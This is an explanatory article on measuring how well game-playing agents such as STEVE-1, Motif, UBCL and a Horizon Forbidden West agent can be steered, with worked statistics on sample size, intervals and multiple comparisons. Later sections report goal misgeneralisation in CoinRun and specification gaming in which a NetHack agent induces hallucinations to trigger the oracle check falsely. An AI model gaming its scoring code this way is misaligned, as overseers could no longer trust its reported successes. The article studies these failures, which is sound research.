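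Ten episodes were enough to detect STEVE-1's main results, such as the long dirt prompt's 17.5-block lead over "get dirt", but not small effects. For example, the agent collected an average of 0.7 dirt blocks with the prompt "break a flower" and roughly 0.36 by default. If both have a standard deviation of about 1.3, detecting that difference would take about 230 episodes with the prompt and another 230 without it.

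Extra baseline episodes help only up to a point. Running 110 unconditional episodes against ten prompted ones lowers the smallest detectable difference from 6.3 items to 4.6. An unlimited number of unconditional episodes would lower it only to 4.4, because the average of the ten prompted episodes would still be uncertain.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that it takes about nine complete runs of a benchmark to detect a two-point improvement in an agent's success rate, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

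To choose *n* in advance, the tester needs an estimate of the spread. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot with about ten seeds, calculating the standard deviation *s* of the paired differences, and deciding on the smallest difference Δ worth detecting. For 80% power, the number of worlds is then about

*n* = 7.85 · *s*<sup>2</sup>/Δ<sup>2</sup>.

If *s* is 5 logs and Δ is 2, the formula gives about 49 worlds. But a pilot can underestimate the spread, which makes the experiment too small. If the pilot happened to give an *s* of 3, the formula would give 18 worlds, and the experiment would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a two-log difference. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs afterwards than the formula gives.

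### Intervals for ratios

STEVE-1's best-known figures, such as 75 times as much dirt as the unconditional agent, have no published intervals. A common approximation for a ratio *A*/*B* is

(*A*/*B*) · exp(±1.96 · √((SE<sub>A</sub>/*A*)<sup>2</sup> + (SE<sub>B</sub>/*B*)<sup>2</sup>)).

Suppose the ratio of 75 compares the long prompt's average of 26.7 blocks with the unconditional agent's 0.36, and the unconditional agent's standard deviation was 1.3 blocks over 110 separate worlds. The standard error is then about 11% of the average for the prompted agent and 35% for the unconditional one, which gives an interval of roughly 37 to 154 for the ratio.

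Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small default average. The difference between the two averages is much more certain, at about 20 to 33 blocks. With only ten unconditional episodes, the interval for the default average would include zero, and the ratio could be arbitrarily large. A paper that reports a ratio should therefore also report the difference and both averages.

If the prompted and unconditional agents play in the same worlds, the tester can bootstrap the ratio by resampling whole worlds, keeping the two counts from each world together. The tester should divide the prompted agent's average count by the unconditional agent's, rather than average the ratios from each world, because the unconditional agent's count would be zero in many worlds, leaving the ratio undefined.

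### Many comparisons in one table

Comparing eleven goals with the unconditional agent on four metrics takes 44 tests. If no prompt had any effect, about two of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 90% if the tests were independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 44 tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0011, which raises the detectable difference with ten episodes from about six items to about nine. Holm's method gives the same protection but loses less power. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/44, the next with 0.05/43, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

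STEVE-1's dirt table has five prompts and therefore ten pairs. Using Welch's test and assuming the 2.262 multiplier, six of the pairs have *p*-values below 0.001 and pass easily. The other four are:

| Pair | *p*-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "collect seeds" and "get dirt" | 0.002 | 0.0125 | Different |
| "dig as far as possible" and "get dirt" | 0.008 | 0.0167 | Different |
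| "break a flower" and "collect seeds" | 0.04 | 0.025 | Unresolved |
| "collect seeds" and "dig as far as possible" | 0.22 | 0.05 | Unresolved |

Bonferroni would set the threshold at 0.005 for every pair and would miss the difference between the two digging prompts. Neither method finds a difference between "break a flower" and "collect seeds".

Recent papers in other fields use Holm's method for similar tables. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) applies it within named groups of tests, and notes that its intervals are probably too narrow because runs with the same seed are not independent. *GoAnt* (2026) applies it to all the comparisons in a table, with five seeds for each method. It also calculates that a common rank-based test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0079 with five runs on each side. With ten comparisons, Holm's method requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.005, so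 no difference would be significant even if every run of one method beat every run of the other. Anyone who trains five agents per method should therefore plan very few comparisons.

Someone running a steering test can limit the correction for multiple comparisons to the predictions written down before the runs. A surprising result elsewhere in the table then needs a new experiment to confirm it.

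### Choosing the prompt on the runs you report

A tester who tries several prompts and publishes the best one will overestimate how well it works. Suppose ten wordings all have a true average of 9 blocks and a standard deviation of 5. If each is run for ten episodes, the best can be expected to average about 11.4 blocks by luck alone. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias, and it grows with the number of settings tried.

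Lifshitz and colleagues report that their short prompts came from earlier work or were the first they tried, so selection should not have inflated those results. They wrote the long prompts to improve performance and do not report how many versions they tested. Even so, luck is not a plausible explanation for the dirt result. If they had tested 100 equally good prompts, the best score would have beaten the prompts' true average by only about four blocks, and the long prompt beat "get dirt" by 17.5.

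They also do not say whether they tuned λ on separate episodes. If they used the same episodes, the exact multiples may be somewhat too high, but the gains from guidance are far too large for the choice of λ to explain.

The remedy is to choose the prompt and λ in one set of worlds, then report results only from new worlds. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach as a reasonable starting point, but note that the first stage may not find the best setting. That is a problem when measuring the best possible performance, but a steering test only needs an unbiased estimate for the prompt it uses.

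Results from a tuned prompt are a poor guide to how the agent responds to ordinary users. To measure that, the tester could ask 20 people to each write a request for dirt, run every request in the same worlds, average the results for each request, and calculate the confidence interval from the 20 averages. The gap between STEVE-1's results with short and long dirt prompts suggests that the wording may well affect the results more than the choice of world does.

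## What have similar tests found in other games?

Outside Minecraft, researchers have steered game-playing agents in other ways. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) changed the reward an agent learns from, so each new goal required training a new agent. *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025) trained one agent that takes a list of numbers describing how it should play. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) took trained agents that had no goal input and changed values inside their networks during play.

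| | Motif | UBCL | Policy Gradient Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | NetHack | A custom arena game for two teams of two | Football |
| Form of the goal | A sentence in a language model's prompt | Six target numbers | A vector added inside the network |
| Changing the goal | Requires training a new agent | Takes effect in the next episode | Requires a new vector but no retraining |
| What the test checks | More of the target than with a neutral prompt | A match between requested and achieved amounts | More of the target than the unaltered team |
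| Sample | Five training seeds per prompt | 50 games per target | Five matches per condition |
| Side effects reported | None | The other five numbers | Goal difference |

### Motif: a new agent for every prompt

In NetHack, a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects gold. Short messages such as "You kill the newt!" describe what happens. Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model, and asked which was the better sign of good play. They used about 500,000 pairs to train a reward model to imitate Llama 2's choices, then used that model's rewards to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

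To steer the agent, they added one of three instructions to Llama 2's prompt. Each asked for one behaviour and ruled out the other two:

| Agent | Instruction to the language model | Change in target metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Prefer gold, never combat or going deeper | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Prefer going deeper, never combat or gold | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
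| Monster Slayer | Prefer combat, never gold or going deeper | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

The baseline agent learned from the same prompt without the added instruction. Llama 2's task in that prompt was to judge progress in NetHack, so the prompt was neutral but still included a goal.

All three intervals exclude zero. Unlike STEVE-1's intervals, they account for variation between training runs, but they don't account for variation in wording, because each goal's instruction was worded only one way. On another NetHack task, Klissarov and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt produced an agent with a completely different strategy.

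The 17% increase for the Descender may understate the effect. Klissarov and colleagues describe the metric as the dungeon level reached, and the game starts on level 1, so an agent that never descends still scores 1. If the average level rose by 17%, from 3 to about 3.5, the number of descents would rise by about 25%, from 2 to 2.5.

A bigger problem is that the paper reports each agent's result only on its own target metric, so readers can't tell whether the Gold Collector killed fewer monsters than the baseline agent, as its prompt intended, or more. Any useful hint about NetHack might also improve an agent's play in general. In a separate test, adding a sentence of general advice to the prompt significantly raised the game score. An agent that survives longer has more time to find gold, kill monsters and go deeper, so some of each gain could have come from better play. A table of all three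 metrics for all three agents would show how much.

The training method also gives reason to doubt that the prohibitions worked. Messages in the lower half of the reward model's ranking earned zero reward, so the Gold Collector gained nothing from low-ranked messages about combat but wasn't punished for them either. Killing a monster may also keep it alive to collect more gold.

The combat prompt had one side effect on the reward model. The messages that rose most in the model's ranking included the game's question about whether to attack the player's own dog, although attacks on the pet were among the least preferred events under the standard prompt. The paper does not report how often the Monster Slayer attacked its pet.

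The finished agent never sees the prompt, so this experiment tests whether a training method is steerable. *MaestroMotif* (2024), a follow-up, lets users steer the agent after training. It first trains a set of skills, and a language model then turns a user's request into a program that chooses among them.

### UBCL: asking for an exact amount

A user may want a particular amount of some behavior, such as an opponent that earns 40% of its points from combat. Testing this means comparing what the agent did with what the user requested.

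In Cilan and Özgövde's game, players score points by collecting coins, collecting diamonds or killing opponents. Coins are safe, but diamonds appear near roaming characters that kill on contact. Six statistics, each between 0 and 1, describe how an agent plays:

- the shares of its points that come from coins, diamonds and kills (three numbers)
- its total score, as a fraction of a theoretical maximum
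- its average distance from its teammate
- the share of the map it visits

The agent sees its current statistics *b*<sub>t</sub> and a target *b*\*, which training picks at random for each episode. At every step, it earns a reward for moving closer to the target:

reward = λ · (|*b*<sub>t−1</sub> − *b*\*| − |*b*<sub>t</sub> − *b*\*|) / |*b*\*|.

Here λ is a scaling constant, set to 10, and has nothing to do with guidance strength. All the statistics start at zero, so when the rewards are added up, everything cancels except the first and last distances:

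total reward = 10 · (1 − |*b*<sub>final</sub> − *b*\*| / |*b*\*|).

A perfect match earns 10. An agent that ends as far from the target as it started earns 0.

Cilan and Özgövde tested 11 targets, including aggressive players, diamond collectors and explorers. For each one, they ran 50 games in which the other players had random targets. They define two measures for each statistic:

precision = (1/*N*) Σ |achieved<sub>i</sub> − target|

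consistency = standard deviation of the achieved values.

Lower is better for both measures, despite their names. Suppose the target is 0.4. An agent that achieves 0.2 in one game and 0.6 in the next is right on average, but its precision is 0.2, the same as that of an agent that achieves 0.6 both times. The paper's charts show the gap between an agent's average and the target. This can hide errors, because the gap would be zero for the first agent.

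Neither measure shows steering at a single target, since an agent that always achieves 0.4 looks perfect when the target is 0.4. The tester has to vary the request and see how far the result moves with it. If M(0.8) is the average result when the request is 0.8, then

slope = [M(0.8) − M(0.2)] / (0.8 − 0.2).

A slope of 1 means that the result moves as much as the request, and a slope of 0 means that the request has no effect. Four imaginary agents show why the slope is worth reporting alongside the error:

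| Agent | Result for 0.2 | Result for 0.5 | Result for 0.8 | Mean error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as asked | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.2 too high | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Responds half as much as it should | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The agent that is always 0.2 too high has the same error as the one that ignores its request, although a user could correct for this by asking for 0.2 less. If requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores them and always achieves 0.5 has an average error of 0.25, so only errors well below that are evidence of steering.

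The UBCL agent generally came close to its targets, and its averages moved as the targets changed. In 1,250 further games with varied targets, it was most accurate on the sources of its points and least accurate on distance from its teammate, which also depends on the teammate's behavior and separate target. It also moved more than requested. Cilan and Özgövde suggest that very low movement targets were impossible to meet, but they do not report slopes, which would help show whether the agent instead moves too much whatever the target.

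Some missed targets are weak evidence about steering because the game makes them hard to reach. For example, the agent fell short when the target combined a high total score with points mainly from coins. Coins are worth much less than diamonds, and other players compete for them.

For comparison, Cilan and Özgövde trained another agent for just as long, but only to maximise its own score. Over 50 games, this agent settled into a single style, much like UBCL's diamond collector. On a map of styles from 1,000 games, it occupied a small region while UBCL covered a broad one. The match between UBCL's targets and its results is better evidence of steering than this variety, because an agent that ignored its target and picked a style at random would also cover a broad region.

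They also compared UBCL with CARI, an earlier method in which the user sets reward weights instead of targets. CARI mostly produced extreme styles. To see why, suppose points come only from coins and kills, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is then highest when every point comes from coins. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect, so no choice of weights reliably produces a player that gets 40% of its points from coins.

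### Policy Gradient Steering: more passes from a finished team

Poupart and colleagues started with football teams that other researchers had already trained. To encourage passing, they collected matches and gave a reward for each completed pass. They then calculated how the values in one layer of the network would have to change to make the actions that led to those passes more likely. Averaging these changes gives a vector *v*, which the program adds to the layer's values *h* throughout later matches:

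*h* → *h* + α*v*.

They chose α, which sets the vector's strength, so that the team's action probabilities changed by roughly a fixed amount. Removing the vector restores the original team exactly, so the baseline is the same network without the goal.

The main test used a team called group_pressure, which wins the ball back often but rarely passes. Each condition had five full matches against the same team policy. The figures are averages with standard deviations:

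| Condition | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered team | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 | −0.2 ± 0.8 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 | −0.4 ± 1.1 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 | −0.4 ± 0.5 |

The steered team completed about five times as many passes. The random vector changed the action probabilities by a similar amount but had no such effect, so general disruption does not explain the increase. The team completed about 47% of its attempted passes with or without steering, so it passed more often but no more accurately.

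With five matches per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the increase in completed passes runs from about 4 to 43, treating the matches as unrelated. It is even less clear whether the team played worse. Goal difference fell by 0.6 per match, with an interval from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 0.8. The paper does not report how the passing vector affected shots or how often the team won the ball back.

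Other tests were less successful. Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passes, shots and ball recoveries in four teams, using each team's own matches to compute the vectors. The target count rose in only five of the 12 cases. When they used matches from whichever team was best at the behaviour, it rose in four of nine. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between matches, but a team called flank_pass completed 70.2 passes per match when unaltered and 28.2 when steered to pass more (*p* about 0.002).

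The result for group_pressure also varied, with steering towards passing giving 12.0 completed passes in this wider set of tests instead of 29.8. Its average without steering ranged from 1.8 to 9.0 across the paper's experiments, so a ratio such as "five times as many" depends heavily on which matches serve as the baseline. Poupart and colleagues describe choosing the matches used to compute the vector as a central challenge.

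The result was cleaner in a small grid world with two routes to a goal. The unaltered agent took the upper route 43% of the time. Steering towards the upper route raised this to 82%, and steering towards the lower route raised the use of that route from 57% to 83%. Steering made the paths only slightly longer. Testing both directions is useful because a vector that only disrupted the agent would be unlikely to increase the use of whichever route was targeted.

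A chess experiment shows how a vector for one goal can also affect others. The researchers computed separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers). On average, a tactic's own vector made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely, while all three vectors together made it about 2.2 times as likely. This is evidence that the vectors combine well, as the researchers say, but it also means that vectors for other tactics helped. Part of each vector's effect may therefore be a general push towards tactical moves.

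### Combat styles with the goal switched off

Game studios want agents that play in different ways so they can test how a game works for different players. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at Electronic Arts, 2019) distinguishes an agent's skill, meaning how efficiently it completes its task, from its style. This is close to the distinction between competence and steerability, since a user may want to change the agent's style while it keeps winning.

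The most thorough test of this kind comes from Sony. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained an agent to fight machines in the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*. The agent's reward has a fixed part for fighting well and a part for following the requested style:

reward = task reward + Σ θ<sub>i</sub> · (reward for style *i*).

The agent receives the weights θ as part of its input. When they are all set to zero, the same network plays in its default style, whereas SIMA's agent without language was trained separately. The team tested 20 styles, including this default, against 19 enemies in three places. They ran ten fights per combination for each of five training seeds, for a total of 57,000 fights.

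The test measured every type of damage under every style, so side effects are visible. The requested type generally dominated. By default, the agent relied on a powerful weapon called the Skykiller, and a negative weight reduced its use. This is a good test of suppression because default use was high enough for a drop to show.

Three other styles asked the agent to remove particular parts from the machines. Under these styles, it removed more than twice as many parts as under the others, but asking for one kind of part also increased the removal of other kinds. Because the reward counted destroyed parts as removed, the agent learned to blow them off with the Skykiller, which is probably not what a player making the request would have had in mind.

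The team also trained specialist agents on one style each, which helps separate weak steering from a difficult request:

| Style | Style score, steerable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, steerable agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

For melee and shock, the style score is the share of damage that matches the request, and for canisters it is the share of canisters removed. An agent trained only to remove canisters scored no higher than the prompted agent's 0.37, so that score is not evidence of weak steering. An agent trained only for shock damage matched that style more closely than the prompted agent but won far fewer fights.

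Following a style can make an agent perform worse. In one analysis, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40% as the melee weight increased. The table's 83% comes from a weight close to the maximum, averaged over all enemies, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, a similar agent could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop by saving fuel or tyres, but its laps were two to three seconds slower.

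When Capobianco and colleagues switched the requested weapon mid-fight, the *Horizon* agent responded in an average of 3.5 actions, or 0.7 seconds, whereas the robots described earlier often carried on with their old task. One likely reason is that the team reused each recorded moment with four other randomly chosen style requests and recalculated the reward for each. The same scene appeared with many different goals, so the agent could not infer its goal from the scene. Without this step, both style scores and win rates dropped significantly against the two hardest enemies.

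They also tested requests for exact amounts, using a simulated humanoid that can walk with steps of 0.3 to 0.65 metres. The humanoid came within a small margin of the requested step length about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% for an agent trained without style inputs.

### Language models with a persona

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) tested whether describing a personality in the prompt steers how language models play a strategy game called PERIL. Personas alone produced little variation in the rules of thumb that guided play. The differences were much clearer when the researchers used a personality questionnaire to translate each persona into those rules.

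Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, gave six language models 480 fixed positions from the board game Ludo. Each model chose a move with no persona and with each of four personas: aggressive, greedy, safe and unforgiving. Because the positions and rules stay the same, this design can isolate the effect of the persona. They also presented identical boards with two histories, one neutral and one describing an earlier conflict between players. The conflict history measurably shifted the models' moves, so a tester who varies the persona should keep the rest of the prompt the same. None of the six models tested is a current frontier model, and newer ones may respond differently.

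## What do the results leave unproven about controllability?

In a steering test, the tester chooses the agent's goal. If the same agent plays the same worlds with and without the prompt "chop a tree" and collects more logs with it, the prompt caused the increase, apart from chance variation, which a confidence interval accounts for. Recordings of human play can't establish this kind of causation, because a player who says "I'm going to chop wood" is often already standing beside a tree, which could explain both the remark and the logs.

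Write *m*<sub>w</sub>(*g*) for the number of logs the agent collects in world *w* under goal *g*. The test estimates

effect = average over *w* of [*m*<sub>w</sub>(chop) − *m*<sub>w</sub>(0)].

The results show an effect of the goal prompt on only one metric, for one trained agent, in worlds like the ones tested. To measure that effect, both results in the comparison have to come from the same network, so STEVE-1's comparison with VPT can't establish it.

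The effect also includes every way the prompt can change the log count. The agent may look for trees, as the user asked, or it may wander into forests and hit whatever is in front of it, which also raises the count but isn't what the user asked for.

### The intended goal or something that goes with it

STEVE-1 sometimes attacked whichever animal was nearest after seeing a clip of someone punching a cow. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They note that the behaviour is useful when there is no cow to hit and is a mistake only when one is within reach.

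*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, a game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

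An agent like this can still collect a lot of coins, because many lie in its path. In another experiment with the game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

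Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the problem more strictly as one where the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well.

One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing points. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place. They class only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competent.

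None of these agents took a goal prompt; their intended goal was whatever the reward was for. But the same ambiguity can arise between a prompt and its training clips, and comparing the prompt with an unrelated goal will not expose it. An agent that hits the nearest animal whenever someone asks for a cow will hit far more cows under "hit a cow" than under "break leaves". The tester needs a closely related goal, and worlds where the nearest animal is not always a cow. For example, each world could contain one cow and one sheep, with the cow nearer in half of them. The table shows how often two imaginary agents would hit the cow first.

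| Agent | Prompt | Cow nearer | Sheep nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | "hit a cow" | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the prompt | "hit a sheep" | 0% | 0% |
| Hits the nearest animal | Either | 100% | 0% |

The metric is the share of episodes in which the agent hits the cow first, averaged over both kinds of world. Changing the prompt from sheep to cow raises this share from 0% to 100% for the first agent and does not change it for the second.

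It is hard to predict which feature an agent has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, including new colours and shapes. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

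Brown and Young also found that agents trained on one object and then on another kept their preference for features of the first. STEVE-1 was also trained in two stages, first as VPT and then with goals. Results from small maze agents without prompts are weak evidence about a network like STEVE-1, but they are a reason to check whether its preferences from the first stage survived the second.

Language models have preferences of this kind too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so the success rate alone would not have revealed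 the detours.

### Reaching the target by the wrong route

The target metric can be flawed. In NetHack, the oracle is a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find it, combining a reward for success with the Motif reward, which came from a language model's preferences. The agent was recorded as succeeding about 30% of the time, on a task where nobody had made real progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level, so it can't have reached the oracle in most of the recorded successes.

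The agent had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the oracle, and the code that checked for the oracle recorded a success.

This is specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward or the scoring code. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward and the code are correct. An agent trained on the success reward alone did not find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the Motif reward, which mostly encouraged sensible play, gave the Motif agent the survival skills needed to exploit the flaw.

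The researchers then reworded the language model's prompt without much changing its meaning and trained another agent, which went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The rewording had a large, unrequested effect on strategy, and success rates alone could not have shown which strategy an agent used. In a corrected version of the task, where success does not count during hallucinations, Motif still did well but succeeded less often.

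A second metric would have revealed the exploit. Every real success requires the agent to reach at least the sixth level, so the tester can report the share of recorded successes in which it did. In Minecraft, the number of log blocks broken is a good check on the number of logs picked up, because an agent could keep raising the second count by dropping and picking up the same log. STEVE-1 had little reason to learn this, since its training never rewarded it for logs. The risk is much greater when the same code both trains and scores the agent.

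### Goals that go against a habit

Most of the prompts in the Minecraft tests asked for things that players often do anyway. The clearest conflict between a prompt and what players usually do was in VPT's crafting failure, where an agent with the materials for a stone pickaxe often made that instead of the wooden one it was asked for. The robots that reached for the usual groceries failed in the same way.

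A prompt that works well for an undecided agent may hardly affect one with a strong habit. Suppose a prompt doubles the odds that the agent makes the wooden pickaxe instead of the stone one. Classifier-free guidance raises that factor of 2 to the power 1 + λ, so at λ = 6 the odds rise 128-fold.

| Chance of the wooden pickaxe with no goal | With the prompt, λ = 0 | With the prompt, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
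| 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% |

The prompt has the same strength in every row. A tester who tried only the first case would conclude that the agent is easy to steer, which is false in the last case.

To test whether a goal prompt can override an agent's habits, a tester can run the agent without a goal and save states from which it does one particular thing at least 90% of the time. From each of those states, the tester then asks for something else that is equally possible and measures the share of runs in which the agent does that first. Control runs should make the usual action impossible, for instance by taking away the agent's stone. If the agent then makes a wooden pickaxe when asked, but doesn't when it has stone, it has the skill and its habit is keeping it from following the prompt.

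### Goals that forbid something

There is even less evidence about prohibitions. Two of Motif's three prompts ruled out combat, but the published results don't show whether either resulting agent fought less.

Prohibitions are hard to express in STEVE-1 because its goals are short clips, and no clip shows a player specifically not chopping trees. One possible workaround is to set λ below −1 in the guidance formula, which reverses the goal's effect. A clip of tree-chopping would then make the agent less likely to do whatever the clip normally encourages, which might include walking forwards.

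For an agent that reads text, the tester could compare three prompts:

- "collect seeds"
- "collect seeds near the trees"
- "collect seeds but leave the trees alone"

The metric is the number of log blocks the agent breaks per minute within reach of a tree. This count should be lowest under the third prompt, but the seed count should not drop, since an agent that freezes also breaks no logs. The second prompt tests whether the agent simply responds to the word "trees". If both prompts that mention trees raise the log count, the agent has missed the prohibition.

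A lower average is also not the same as obedience. Someone who forbids an action usually wants it never to happen, and that takes many runs to support. If an agent breaks the rule in none of *n* episodes, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of violations is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 such episodes.

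### Goals that take many steps

STEVE-1 never trained on a goal more than ten seconds ahead. Lifshitz and colleagues found that performance tended to fall when they raised this limit too far. In the runs where the agent built towers and made planks, they chose the order of the steps themselves and switched prompts halfway. Those runs show control over each step, but not that the agent can turn "build a tower" into a plan.

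After 60 million frames of training, the agent sometimes gathered logs and built a low tower when given only the tower prompt. The developers think it did this because their clip showed a tower made of logs.

Long goals need a different kind of comparison because so many of them begin in the same way. A boat and a wooden pickaxe both require logs, planks and a crafting table, so an agent's first few minutes say little about which one it is trying to make. The tester can give each goal to an agent that is skilled enough to make either item, and record two numbers:

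- the share of runs that reach a crafting table with enough planks for both
- the share of those runs that go on to make the requested item

The first mostly measures skill and the second mostly measures steering. But the runs that reach the table under one prompt may differ from those that reach it under the other. To compare the prompts fairly, the tester should also save some states at the table and run both prompts from each one.

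### Ability or direction

A failure on any of these tests could mean that the agent was unable to do what the prompt asked, or that it was doing something else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

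GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score the agent is capable of − random score).

All three scores are averages. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than it would by acting randomly.

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17. Two imaginary models could score as follows:

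| | Careless expert | Diligent beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Best average height it is capable of | 16.8 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Actual average height | 16.2 cm | 16.0 cm |
| GD | 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 | 1.0/1.0 = 1 |

The expert builds the taller tower but has the lower goal-directedness, because it does not use all of its skill.

To estimate what a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to work out the height of a block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made similar measurement errors and always chose the pair of blocks that seemed tallest. All eight models they tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its estimated best. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores can't be used to judge current ones.

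The measure needs one change before it can serve as a measure of steerability. Suppose random actions produce no logs, an agent collects 4 by default and 6 under "chop a tree", and it is capable of 10. Its GD is 6/10, or 0.6. An agent that ignored the prompt and stuck to its default would still score 0.4. Replacing the random score with M(0) removes the credit for habit:

(M(chop) − M(0)) / (best − M(0)) = (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.33.

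The agent that ignores its prompt now scores 0. For an agent that already chops as fast as it can, the formula gives 0/0, which is appropriate because the prompt can't make it chop any faster.

Estimating the best possible score is the hard part. If the agent takes 10 seconds to reach a new tree and 5 to cut a log, it could collect about 10 logs in two and a half minutes by cutting one log from each tree. But the tester has to prompt the agent to measure those times, so an agent that ignores its prompts will look incapable. The definition of capability that Shah and colleagues use suggests briefly training a copy of the agent on the task instead and seeing how good it gets.

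An agent with a low score may still be pursuing a goal other than the one in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the prompted goal, and point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. Such a model might stop measuring blocks because it is pursuing one of those goals very well.

### One goal in one run

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which describes how four copies of a general-purpose coding agent started with nothing in a random world and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs. They wrote 2,783 of them over 27 hours and 14 minutes, and died 605 times. Nobody gave them a strategy, assigned them roles or helped them during the run.

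The agents showed remarkable competence in finding a distant underground portal. They threw two of the game's magic eyes from different places, recorded their flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. This was not trivial, even though they played on Easy difficulty and their programs could detect blocks behind solid rock.

The dragon experiment does not test steerability, because it had only one goal. The dragon is also an obvious goal, and Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so the same team might well have gone after it if told only to play the game. It is hard to believe that they would have done so if asked to build a library, but nobody has run that comparison.

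A single run is also weak evidence of reliability. It was the researchers' first attempt, so they did not pick a lucky run out of many, but one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 2.5%.

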